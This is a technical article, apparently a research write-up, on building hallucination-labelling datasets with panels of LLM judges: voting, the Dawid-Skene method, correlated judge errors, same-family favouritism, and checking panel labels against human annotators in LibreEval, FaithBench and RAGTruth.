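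On LibreEval's synthetic responses, where errors are far more common, the same majority vote would get only 0.7% of its "hallucinated" labels wrong.

The results depend even more on the weakest judge. If one of the three judges has a sensitivity of only 0.65 and a specificity of 0.70, roughly Qwen-2.5-7B's level in the tests by Tamber and colleagues, the majority misses 11% of errors, and 26% of its "hallucinated" labels are wrong. That is still better than one strong judge alone, but most of the benefit of voting is lost. Nearly all the extra false alarms are clean responses that the weak judge and only one of the strong judges labelled "hallucinated".

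Adding judges helps if they are equally good. A majority vote of five would miss 3% of errors, and 1% of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. But all these figures assume that the judges make mistakes independently, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) argues that correlated mistakes leave real panels with far fewer effective votes than judges.

In FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues average the judges' results instead of taking a vote. For each model on the leaderboard, they calculate the percentage of responses that each of the three judges considers accurate, then take the mean of the three percentages. These percentages can differ widely. On the public questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro considered 70.8% of o1-mini's responses accurate, Claude 63.1% and GPT-4o only 50.2%. Averaging balances harsh judges against lenient ones, which is reasonable for ranking models, but it doesn't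 label individual responses.

Averaging the judges' estimates does not cancel mistakes that the judges make at the same rate. Each judge in the worked example flags 76.5 + 45.5 = 122 responses, so the individual estimates and their average all put the hallucination rate at 12.2%, while the true rate is 9%. The majority vote gives 9.1%, because its few misses and false alarms nearly offset each other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to remove this bias when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known. In the example, the corrected rate is (0.122 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.09.

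FACTS Grounding uses a vote for one decision, whether to disqualify a response for dodging the user's request. All three judges must agree to disqualify it. Requiring unanimity makes sense because the aim is to remove only the worst cases. This rule lowers the models' scores by just 1% to 5%.

### Estimating each judge's error rates from the votes

Majority voting counts every judge equally, which seems wasteful when one is clearly weaker. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each judge is without knowing any of the right answers. It relies on the fact that a good judge tends to agree with the other good judges. It alternates between estimating the labels from the judges' error rates and estimating the error rates from the labels, until both stop changing.

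Suppose judges A, B and C vote on 100 responses:

| Votes | Responses | Majority label | Probability of hallucination after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three flag | 10 | Hallucinated | 0.99 |
| A and B flag, C passes | 8 | Hallucinated | 0.97 |
| C and one of A or B flag | 2 (one each) | Hallucinated | 0.39 |
| Only A or only B flags | 10 (five each) | Clean | 0.09 |
| Only C flags | 15 | Clean | 0.002 |
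| All three pass | 55 | Clean | Under 0.001 |

One round goes like this:

1. Start from the majority labels, which give 20 hallucinated responses and 80 clean ones.
2. Estimate each judge's rates as if those labels were true. A flagged 19 of the 20 and 5 of the 80, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its false alarm rate 0.0625. B has the same rates. C flagged 12 of the 20 and 15 of the 80, which gives 0.60 and 0.1875.
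3. Use these rates to recompute the probability for each pattern of votes. Take the response that A and C flagged and B passed. If it is hallucinated, the votes have a weight of 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0057. If it is clean, the weight is 0.80 × 0.0625 × 0.9375 × 0.1875 = 0.0088. The probability of hallucination is 0.0057 / (0.0057 + 0.0088) = 0.39.

When the vote is two to one, the label now depends on which judges agree. If A and C flag a response and B does not, C's vote adds little evidence of an error because C flags so many clean responses, while B's vote is evidence against one because B rarely misses a true error. If A and B flag the response and C does not, the probability that it contains an error is 0.97.

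The next round counts each response fractionally, so this one counts as 0.39 of a hallucination. C's estimated sensitivity falls to 0.55, and the probability for the response drops to 0.32. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to yes-or-no votes by model judges, stops after 200 rounds or when no probability changes by more than a ten-millionth. The votes alone can't determine which of the two groups is the hallucinated one, because swapping the group names and reversing every judge's error rates fits the votes equally well. The paper chooses the version that agrees better with the majority votes.

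Dawid and Skene's method assumes that the judges' votes are independent given the true label. If judges A and B make the same mistakes because they are similar models, the method treats their agreement as evidence that both are accurate and lowers its accuracy estimate for judge C when C disagrees, even if C is right. Applied to LibreEval, the method would probably give GPT-4o and Claude more weight than Qwen. That weighting fits what is known about the three models, but the votes would look much the same if GPT-4o and Claude, the two larger models, had learned to make the same mistakes.

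Votes from three judges are not enough to test the assumption that the judges make errors independently. Three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The method also estimates seven numbers, the overall hallucination rate and two error rates per judge, so it can usually fit the data perfectly whether or not the assumption holds. A fourth judge would give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and a poor fit would then be a warning that the assumption is wrong. This seems a good reason to run a fourth judge on at least a sample.

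The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every response. LibreEval's agreement rates make that implausible, so a builder should at least estimate error rates separately for reasoning and default questions.

*AGORA* (2026) compares several ways of combining judges' ratings and proves that if quality is continuous, sorting it into classes leaves an error that adding more items cannot remove. In that case, a plain average can be more accurate than Dawid and Skene's method. The method suits yes-or-no labels better, though hallucinations also vary in degree, from slight exaggeration to pure invention.

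The method's safest use may be to find bad judges. Chen and colleagues applied it to their human annotators after the first round of labelling TRIVIA+, removed several weak ones, and had the rest label the remaining two thirds of the data. That decision only requires the method to rank the annotators roughly correctly, which is much less demanding than relabelling individual responses.

### What to do with split votes

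The three equal judges in the worked example split on 164 of the 1,000 responses, including 34 of the 90 hallucinations. Those splits contain nearly all of the majority's mistakes. The options compare as follows, if the people who review responses are always right:

| Treatment | Responses people review | Wrong labels left | Hallucinations removed from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority label | 0 | 12 | 0 |
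| Review splits with two flags | 36 | 6 | 0 |
| Review all splits | 164 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Discard all splits | 0 | 0.4 | 34 |

**Keeping the majority label** takes no extra work, and the wrong labels that remain may distort test scores less than their number would lead one to expect. When Chen and colleagues replaced the labels on 15% of TRIVIA+ responses with wrong ones that a dissenting annotator had chosen, the plain judge's measured F1 fell from 0.694 to between 0.651 and 0.680, depending on how they picked the labels. Random flips lowered it further. The researchers suspect that annotators dissented on hard cases, where the detector's own mistakes partly cancelled out the wrong labels. That cancellation is largely luck and might not happen with another detector.

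**Escalating** means getting more votes only where the first ones disagree. In the first round of TRIVIA+, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if there were still not three votes for one label, another two did. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, but when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. (If they had been independent and had only two labels to choose from, it would have been 92%.)

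With independent annotators who are each right 77% of the time, this scheme would need about three votes per item on average and would get about 90% of the final labels right, with a coin toss breaking any remaining ties. A fixed panel of three would use about as many votes but get 87% right, because it collects a third vote even on items that the first two had already settled.

The same approach works with model judges, because in a majority vote of three, the third judge matters only when the first two disagree. In the worked example, this happens on 11% of responses, so running the third judge only on those gives exactly the same labels with about 30% fewer calls. But the dataset then lacks the full set of votes needed to estimate error rates or try another voting rule. For LibreEval's order of judges, the savings would be better spent on a third judge at least as strong as the other two,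 since the third judge decides every disagreement.

For future versions of LibreEval, Arize suggests having people label the responses on which the judges split. If agreement rates for the question types missing from the agreement table fall between those for default questions and questions asking for images, the judges split on about 16% to 24% of LibreEval's English responses, or roughly 8,500 to 12,500. Arize had people label 15,024 responses in all languages, so a similar amount of labelling could have covered every English split.

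The reviewers have to be more accurate than the labels they replace, though. In the worked example, the majority is right on 93% of split votes, so a single annotator who is right 77% of the time, as in TRIVIA+, would make those labels worse. Split votes in real data fall on harder examples, so the majority is probably right less often, but people also find those examples harder. It makes sense to require two reviewers to agree before they overturn the panel.

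Reviewers should also start with the most doubtful splits. In the worked example, the majority is wrong on 18% of responses with two flags but only 4% of those with one, so reviewers should check the 36 responses with two flags first. If the judges differ in accuracy, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out that a score based only on the number of votes is the same for every two-to-one split, while the probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method can differ depending on which judges voted which way. In the example with judges A, B and C, the responses at 0.39 need review far more than those at 0.97.

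**Discarding items that split the judges** leaves labels that are almost all correct, but it makes a test set easier. Suppose that 60 of the 90 hallucinations are obvious and each judge catches 95% of them, while 30 are subtle and each judge catches 65%. On average, a judge catches 85% of all the hallucinations. All three judges flag about 51 of the obvious errors but only 8 of the subtle ones. If the builder keeps only unanimous labels, subtle errors fall from a third of the hallucinations to 14%. A new detector with the same abilities as the judges would then have a measured recall of 91% instead of 85%.

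Bazarova and colleagues checked their GPT-4o judge only against responses on which all three human annotators agreed. The annotators labelled about 100 responses from each dataset. Pairs of annotators agreed 78% to 83% of the time, which implies that all three agreed on only about 71% of responses. GPT-4o's average accuracy of 81% and 85% on the two question datasets was therefore measured on the clearer cases, and it would probably have been lower on the rest.

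Their two short-answer datasets also leave out doubtful cases. An answer counted as clean only if it matched the reference exactly, and as hallucinated only if it overlapped little with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. For responses by Mistral-7B, their detector had ROC-AUCs of 0.89 and 0.96 on these datasets, but only 0.60 to 0.76 on three others without this filter. The unfiltered datasets also contain longer responses, which are harder to check, so the filter explains only part of the gap.

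FaithBench deliberately collects disputed passages. Tamber and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B, which had no part in choosing them, had a balanced accuracy of 58.8% on FaithBench, compared with 81.3% on RAGTruth's summaries with the same prompt. A test set that leaves out responses on which the judges split therefore leaves out the kind that FaithBench collects.

In LibreEval, discarding responses with split votes would remove more than half of the synthetic responses to reasoning questions, where models hallucinated most, but only about a tenth of those to default questions. Cleaner labels may justify this loss in training data, though the detector would be trained on fewer subtle errors. A test set should keep the split cases, with labels that people have checked, and the builder should report detectors' scores on them separately from scores on the unanimous cases. The builder can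 give responses that even careful reviewers can't settle a third label, "unclear", and leave them out of the score but keep them in the published data.

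## When the judges make the same mistakes

The calculations for majority voting assumed that judges make mistakes independently, but real judges often mislabel the same responses. If two of three judges make the same mistake, the panel's label is wrong, and if all three make it, the wrong label is unanimous.

Judges can make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text. When a response calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar and the article never does, every judge may pass the statement because their training data contained that fact. Judges that get the same vague instruction about refusals may also all apply it wrongly in the same way. And some responses are hard for any judge, for example when the evidence for a claim is spread over distant sentences.

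*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) shows how strongly models can agree on wrong answers to hard questions. Of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, there were 160 that all 37 models tested got wrong. Each of those 160 had nine wrong options, yet all 37 models chose the same one on one question, and 36 did on six more. If the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option. In some of these cases, the models may have been right and the answer key wrong.

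### How many votes a panel is worth

Score each judge 1 on a response it gets wrong and 0 on one it gets right, and let r be the average correlation between two judges' scores. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same responses. Averaging n unrelated judges divides the variance of the error by n. With correlated judges, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single judge's. The number of independent judges that would do equally well is therefore

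n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three judges with r = 0.5 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 votes. Adding more judges soon helps very little, because the total can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5 that limit is 2 votes, and a hundred judges count as about 1.98.

The formula describes averages, so it doesn't give the number of wrong labels under majority voting, which depends on how the judges share their mistakes. Suppose three judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, label 1,000 responses, of which 90 are hallucinated. A simple assumption is that all three repeat one judge's vote on a random half of the responses and vote independently on the other half, which makes r 0.5. The panel's sensitivity is then halfway between that of one judge and that of an independent majority, (0.85 + 0.939) / 2 = 0.895. Its false alarm rate is (0.05 + 0.00725) / 2 = 0.029.

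| | Never copy | Copy half the time | Always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught, of 90 | 84.5 | 80.5 | 76.5 |
| Clean responses flagged, of 910 | 6.6 | 26.0 | 45.5 |
| "Hallucinated" labels that are wrong | 7% | 24% | 37% |
| Unanimous "hallucinated" labels that are wrong | 0.2% | 26% | 37% |
| Split votes | 164 | 82 | 0 |
| Wrong labels left after people correct every split | 0.4 | 30 | 59 |

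The share of wrong "hallucinated" labels more than triples, from 7% to 24%. A bigger problem for a builder, shown in the last row, is that sending split votes to people leaves 30 of about 36 wrong labels in place. This step removes nearly every mistake when judges are independent, but it can't catch a mistake that all three judges share.

Correlation between judges' errors also affects how many wrong labels we should infer from LibreEval's agreement rates. If three judges are each right with probability a and their errors have pairwise correlation r, the unanimity rate is 1 − 3a(1 − a)(1 − r). LibreEval's judges were unanimous on 90.6% of natural responses to default questions. That rate is consistent with about one wrong majority label in 300 if the judges' errors are independent (r = 0), but also with about one in 25 if the judges copy one another half the time (r = 0.5).

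A low unanimity rate is more informative, because strongly correlated judges seldom disagree. The LibreEval judges were unanimous on only 43.9% of synthetic reasoning questions, and equally accurate judges could not split that often unless r, the correlation between their errors, were 0.25 or less. But if Qwen was the lone dissenter in most of those splits, the errors of GPT-4o and Claude could be much more strongly correlated than that.

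### Measured correlations

The closest measurement to hallucination labelling comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it, or did neither, which is nearly the same task as checking a claim against a context. The majority label from 100 people served as the right answer for each pair. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent.

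The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Even its unanimous labels were wrong 9.1% of the time. Shared difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement may be a poor guide to which items are hard for models.

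These numbers might overstate the problem for hallucination labels. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, and the judges were wrong on about a third of them. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which is slightly more. When all the judges were wrong, they often answered "contradiction". If the right answer was "neither", that mistake would do no harm in a dataset that labels both contradicted and unsupported claims as hallucinated. But the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes on a second sentence-pair set, a third with a different reasoning task, and a set of preference judgments, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on one task.

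*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found shared errors in larger tests of question answering. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Two models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

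The 60% figure can't be used as r. A hallucination label has only two values, so two judges that are both wrong always give the same wrong label. The relevant measure for a panel is how often its judges are wrong on the same responses. Raw agreement is also a poor measure of this, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

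Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that subtracts this chance agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. They warn that this trend could undermine juries of models by making their members less independent.

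Stronger judges should still produce better labels in most cases. If the three judges in the table made half as many mistakes but copied one another three quarters of the time, about 17% of their "hallucinated" labels would be wrong, down from 24%.

Running one judge several times is cheaper than running three different judges, but the extra votes add even less information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled repeated votes from single models on a test of which of two answers better follows an instruction. The correlation between a model's errors across votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth only 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they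 would have if their errors were independent.

Yang and colleagues also found that a formula that included the measured correlation predicted the accuracy of the repeated-vote panels to within two percentage points, while the usual formula, which assumes independence, was typically off by eight or nine. So a builder who knows the correlation, r, can make a decent estimate of how much accuracy extra votes will add.

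### FaithJudge and the judge left out of the vote

In FaithJudge, a single judge beat a vote of three on the same data, so the paper is often relevant to arguments about panels. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article. To check one, Tamber and colleagues put the other nine into the judge's prompt with their human annotations. The annotations give each suspect span, the related part of the article, and the label Unwanted, Benign or Questionable.

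The examples probably help because models that summarise the same article make mistakes on the same passages. An annotation explaining that "Hourglass" isn't on James Taylor's album would help the judge catch another summary with that mistake. As the number of examples grew, the judge caught noticeably more errors and passed slightly fewer clean summaries. The method also worked outside FaithBench, raising the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on RAGTruth's business descriptions from 75.1% with an ordinary prompt to 85.1%. The method was less reliable for true additions, passing 50 of the 84 summaries that annotators had labelled Benign.

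On FaithBench's clear cases, o3-mini scored 84.0% and the three-judge vote scored 80.7%. Since o3-mini wasn't one of the three judges, this shows only that three weaker judges voting together didn't match one stronger judge, not that voting made the results worse. The vote scored about one point higher than GPT-4o, the best of the three, but that gain could be chance, because with only 599 summaries each figure is uncertain by about three points.

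Adding o3-mini as a fourth judge didn't help, but this isn't a clean test either. Four judges can tie, and Tamber and colleagues counted ties as hallucinated, so any two judges could flag a summary even if the other two disagreed.

Their appendix has a fairer comparison, with three judges of more similar strength: o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The last column below is a rough calculation of the result the vote would have given if the judges' mistakes were independent and each judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity.

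| Balanced accuracy | Best judge | Vote of three | Vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 85.1% | 85.8% | 93% |
| RAGTruth, questions | 85.4% | 83.8% | 93% |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 84.9% | 88.0% | 93% |
| FaithBench, all summaries | 77.6% | 79.1% | 86% |

The vote beat the best judge on three of the four sets, so panels can help when no member is much weaker than the rest. But the gains are far smaller than they would be if the judges made their mistakes independently. To produce votes this inaccurate, the judges would have to copy one another roughly 55% to 98% of the time, which suggests that copying half the time is not a pessimistic assumption. The figures for independent judges would be a few points lower if the judges' sensitivity and specificity differed a lot, but probably not low enough to match the actual votes.

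FaithJudge may make the judges more alike, because every judge sees the same annotated examples. Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong annotations in FaithBench, and each one can mislead the whole panel at once. These copying rates may therefore not apply to a panel like LibreEval's, which uses no annotated examples.

### Judges that label their own family's responses

When GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a LibreEval response, the same model was also one of the three judges that voted on it. If models are less likely to flag hallucinations in their own responses, the judges will have missed some in those responses.

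This favouritism is difficult to measure because a model's own responses may really be better than the others. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to separate favouritism from differences in quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and rated all the answers, and three people also rated each answer. The researchers then estimated how much higher a judge scored its own answers, after allowing for the human ratings and the judge's general leniency.

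GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models that LibreEval used in both roles, favoured their own answers and those of other models from the same company. The effect was small, about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more of this bias when rating logical correctness than when rating most other qualities, and Llama 3 8B was unusually harsh when rating the faithfulness of its own answers.

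Preferences between two answers seem to show a larger effect. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers written by smaller or larger models in their own family and by models from other families. They measured whether a family's answers did better with a judge from that family than with the other judges. By this measure, all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler comparison, of how each judge treated its own family and the others, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, word for word. This accounted statistically for much of the preference, but doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

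Evidence from tasks closer to checking facts is more mixed. In FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues had their three judges rate their own and one another's responses. On the public questions, Claude rated its own responses above Gemini's (87.7% accurate against 83.6%), while the other two judges rated Gemini's higher. On the private questions, Claude also rated Gemini's slightly higher.

*MemLens* (2026) compared a Qwen judge with human labels on 484 answers. The judge was too lenient in 29 cases and too strict in two, but its leniency depended on the type of question, not on which model family had written the answer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), judges from OpenAI and Google did not consistently favor their own families. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen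 judge that scored its own family about 3 points lower than the other judges did, while Gemma and Llama judges scored theirs 3 to 4 points higher.

Favouritism is probably a minor source of wrong labels in LibreEval. Suppose a judge's sensitivity on its own responses fell by eight points, close to the largest preference that Awuni and colleagues found. If the other two judges had a sensitivity of 0.85 and all three made mistakes independently, the panel would miss about 8% of hallucinations in those responses instead of 6%. If the judges copied half the time, these figures would rise to about 13% and 11%, and there would also be many more false alarms. Favouritism matters more to anyone using the labels to compare the models that wrote the responses, because even a small bias could make GPT-4o and Claude appear to hallucinate less than Llama.

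A more serious problem is that judges may also favor unrelated models that make mistakes similar to their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The effect should be weaker for hallucination labels, because a judge given the context relies less on its own knowledge.

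In LibreEval, the panel of judges found almost no outdated information in natural responses. Arize suggests that this is because the judges and the models that wrote the responses had similar training data. If so, the responses may contain few such errors, or the judges may have missed errors they would have made themselves. Only human labels can show which explanation is right.

### The case for a varied panel

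Much of the current enthusiasm for panels comes from a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, they found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge on six datasets. Later results seem to conflict with this finding, partly because researchers compare panels with different baselines. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes the 2024 comparison as one against the average judge. Its own panel also beat its average member, since the panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and its nine members were right 67.5% of the time on average. Compared with its best member, the panel gained only 0.2 points on one dataset and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others.

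*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has a similar result. A vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Correlated mistakes only partly explain the vote's lower accuracy, since weak models can make a vote less accurate even when their errors are independent.

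A builder with no human labels can't know which judge is best, so a panel is a sensible protection against choosing a bad one. The case for a panel is weaker once the builder has used human labels to identify a clearly better judge.

Mixing model families is the usual remedy for correlated mistakes, but in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* it helped only slightly. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.59. LibreEval used an older Claude, but this is still a reason to doubt that agreement between its two strongest judges counts as two independent opinions. Weighting the votes by each judge's estimated accuracy didn't help much either. Dawid and Skene's method closed at most about a tenth of the gap to independent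 voting, and on the main set it did worse than a simple majority vote.

Varied prompts have been tested less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* changed the wording, label order and sampling temperature with almost no effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46. But all nine judges got the same new prompt each time. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), where judges predict the results of A/B tests (trials of two versions of a product), varied the model or prompt between panels. The panels still agreed with each other far more than with the real results. Giving the judges different jobs may help more. For example, one could look for support for each claim and another only for contradictions. A builder would have to check this against human labels.

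Choosing judges that didn't write the responses is easier, and there is little reason not to. A builder with four judges from different families can leave out the one from the same family as the model that wrote the response and still have three votes. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out that judge removes only part of the bias. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) reports that when a second model from the same family rechecked a judge, it recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to misleading cues, such as a claim that most people favour one answer. A model from another family could do better, but the best choice depended on the cue. So the builder should test a new judge on the kinds of error the current panel makes.

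None of these remedies guarantees a low r, so the builder has to measure it. This takes a sample that people have labelled without seeing the judges' votes. For each pair of judges with error rates e₁ and e₂, the correlation is

r = (share both got wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The builder averages r, the correlation between two judges' errors, over all pairs of judges. Clean and hallucinated responses get separate averages because shared false alarms and shared misses harm the dataset in different ways. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 20 of 400 clean responses, or 5%. They should share about one false alarm if their mistakes are independent, and about ten if r is 0.5. A sample of 400 is enough to distinguish these cases easily.

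Measuring how often judges miss the same hallucinations takes a larger sample when hallucinations occur at their natural rate. Two judges that each miss 15% of 100 hallucinations would share about two misses if their misses were independent and nine if they were correlated at r = 0.5. But finding 100 natural hallucinations at LibreEval's rate of 9% takes about 1,100 responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* needed only about 200 items for a stable estimate because its judges were wrong so often.

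The human labels have to be very accurate, because one wrong label makes every judge that was right look wrong on the same response. If people in the example mislabelled five hallucinated responses as clean, two independent judges would seem to share about five false alarms instead of one. The builder should recheck every response on which all the judges disagree with the human label before calculating r.

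If r is high, a fourth or fifth judge is a poor use of money. At r = 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, and five are equivalent to only 1.67. The money is better spent on one stronger judge, or on having people check a random sample of the unanimous labels as well as the labels the judges disagreed on.

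## Checking the panel's labels against people

To find the mistakes that all the judges share, a builder needs people to label some of the same responses. People miss hallucinations too, so the builder also has to check how reliable their labels are. Arize compared LibreEval's panel with human annotators twice, on 100 responses each time, and got very different results.

### LibreEval's two tests

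Arize hired the annotators through the labelling company Labelbox. In the first test, they saw the question, the context and the response, along with the panel's label and an explanation for it. The instructions warned them that the panel might be wrong. In the second test, annotators labelled 100 new responses without seeing the panel's labels. After each test, Arize's researchers reviewed the responses and decided which labels were correct.

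| | Panel's label shown | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators and panel agreed | 96% | 81% |
| Annotators right, according to Arize | 93% | 85% |
| Panel right, according to Arize | 94% | 92% |

Arize concluded that the panel was more reliable than the annotators and kept the panel's vote as the reference label even for the 15,024 responses that also have a human label.

The blind test supports that decision less strongly than the panel's 92% accuracy against the annotators' 85% suggests. The panel and the annotators were both right on 79 responses, both wrong on two, and disagreed on 19. With only two possible labels, exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The panel was right on seven more responses than the annotators, so it must have been right in 13 of the 19 disagreements and the annotators in six. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about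 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the panel's lead runs from about −1 to 15 percentage points. The panel may well be better, but Arize needed a larger test to show it. With the same proportions in 200 responses, the split would have been 26 to 12, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

The figures from the first test can't all be exact. Agreement on 96 of 100 responses leaves four disagreements. If either the panel or the annotators were right in each one, the split was 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, and their scores should differ by four, two or zero. Arize reports 94 and 93. Perhaps the reviewers left out a response they couldn't decide, or the sample wasn't exactly 100. The discrepancy is small, but it is about as large as the "slight edge" that Arize saw for the panel in this test.

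The Arize researchers who decided which labels were right had also built the panel, and they don't mention hiding which label came from whom. The panel's labels came with written explanations, while annotators were asked only for a label. A reviewer may lean towards a label if it's the only one with a fluent argument behind it. Even a small bias could have changed the result, since the annotators would have come out ahead if four of the 19 verdicts had been different.

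The comparison also seems to have been between three judges and one person. If three people voted on every response, each right 85% of the time and making mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the panel. Real annotators share some mistakes, as judges do, so the gain from voting would be smaller.

Some of the annotators' mistakes may come from their instructions. One sentence defines a hallucination as an answer that isn't based on the reference text, and another describes a hallucinated answer as "factually inaccurate". An annotator who followed the first would flag Pete Docter's job title, which is true but not mentioned in the text, while one who followed the second might accept it.

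### What annotators do when they see the panel's label

The annotators disagreed with the panel on 19 responses when its label was hidden and on only four when they could see it. That difference is far too large to be chance. The two samples also seem to have been about equally difficult, because the panel's accuracy was nearly the same on both. Most likely, the annotators deferred to the panel's label when they could see it.

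Annotators were right more often when they saw the panel's label, probably because deferring to it saved them from some mistakes of their own. But the check is meant to catch the panel's mistakes. In the blind test, annotators gave the right label on six of the eight responses that the panel got wrong. In the first test, when they could see the label, the panel got about six wrong, and annotators can have corrected at most two. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that showing the label makes human labels look better while making them much less useful as a check.

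This probably affects most of the human labels in LibreEval. In a broader comparison, Arize reports that people and the panel agreed in 96.1% of cases, almost the same rate as in the first test. If the annotators had done most of this labeling blind, agreement should have been closer to 81%. Users of the dataset should therefore be wary of treating its 15,024 human labels as an independent check.

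The remaining disagreements were over four times more likely on natural responses than on synthetic ones, and most often involved incompleteness and relation errors. If the human-labelled responses have the same mix as the English data, people disagreed with the panel on roughly 7% of natural responses and under 2% of synthetic ones. The true share of doubtful natural labels is probably higher, because annotators deferred so readily.

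An overall accuracy of 92% doesn't show this difference, or whether the panel's mistakes were false alarms or misses. About a third of LibreEval's English labels are "hallucinated". Assuming the blind sample had the same share, about a quarter of the panel's "hallucinated" labels would be wrong if all eight mistakes were false alarms, and none would be wrong if all eight were misses.

### Trained annotators also make mistakes

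Chen and colleagues prepared their annotators for TRIVIA+ much more thoroughly. They gave 18 people two rounds of training, audited their work and sent detailed feedback on systematic mistakes. Annotators had to highlight the phrases in the article that they relied on and rate how difficult each task was. The guide also explains how to label doubtful cases. In one, the response says that the US water polo team scored on three of its five attempts with an extra player, but the article breaks off after "scoring on 3". The right label is Not Mentioned, because the article doesn't give the number of attempts.

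An individual annotator was right only about 77% of the time. During training, two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. The first round of labelling started with two people and added others, up to six in total, only if the first two disagreed, so nobody would review a wrong label that those two had agreed on. In the second round, three people labelled every sample, so the third could record an objection but couldn't outvote the other two.

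RAGTruth's annotators agreed much more often, on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. Niu and colleagues chose annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields. Each annotator saw the context and all six models' responses on one page and marked the hallucinated spans. Two people labelled every response independently, and a third review followed when their labels differed considerably. Many researchers have used RAGTruth as a standard test. Despite the annotators' high agreement, two later teams that relabelled parts of it found far more errors.

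### Relabelling RAGTruth

The first relabelling, Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*), covers 408 question-answering and summarisation responses. According to Yu and colleagues, two annotators reviewed the responses independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Part of the rise could come from a stricter standard or from splitting long passages into several shorter spans. The number of responses with at least one error would be a better measure.

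Yu and colleagues provide that measure with RAGTruth-Enhance, their relabelling of all 2,675 responses in RAGTruth's evaluation split. A language model first audited the responses and flagged the 1,546 (58%) where its judgment differed from the original annotation. Two of the researchers then reviewed each flagged case independently and discussed their differences, which left fewer than 0.5% in dispute. The other 1,129 responses kept their original labels.

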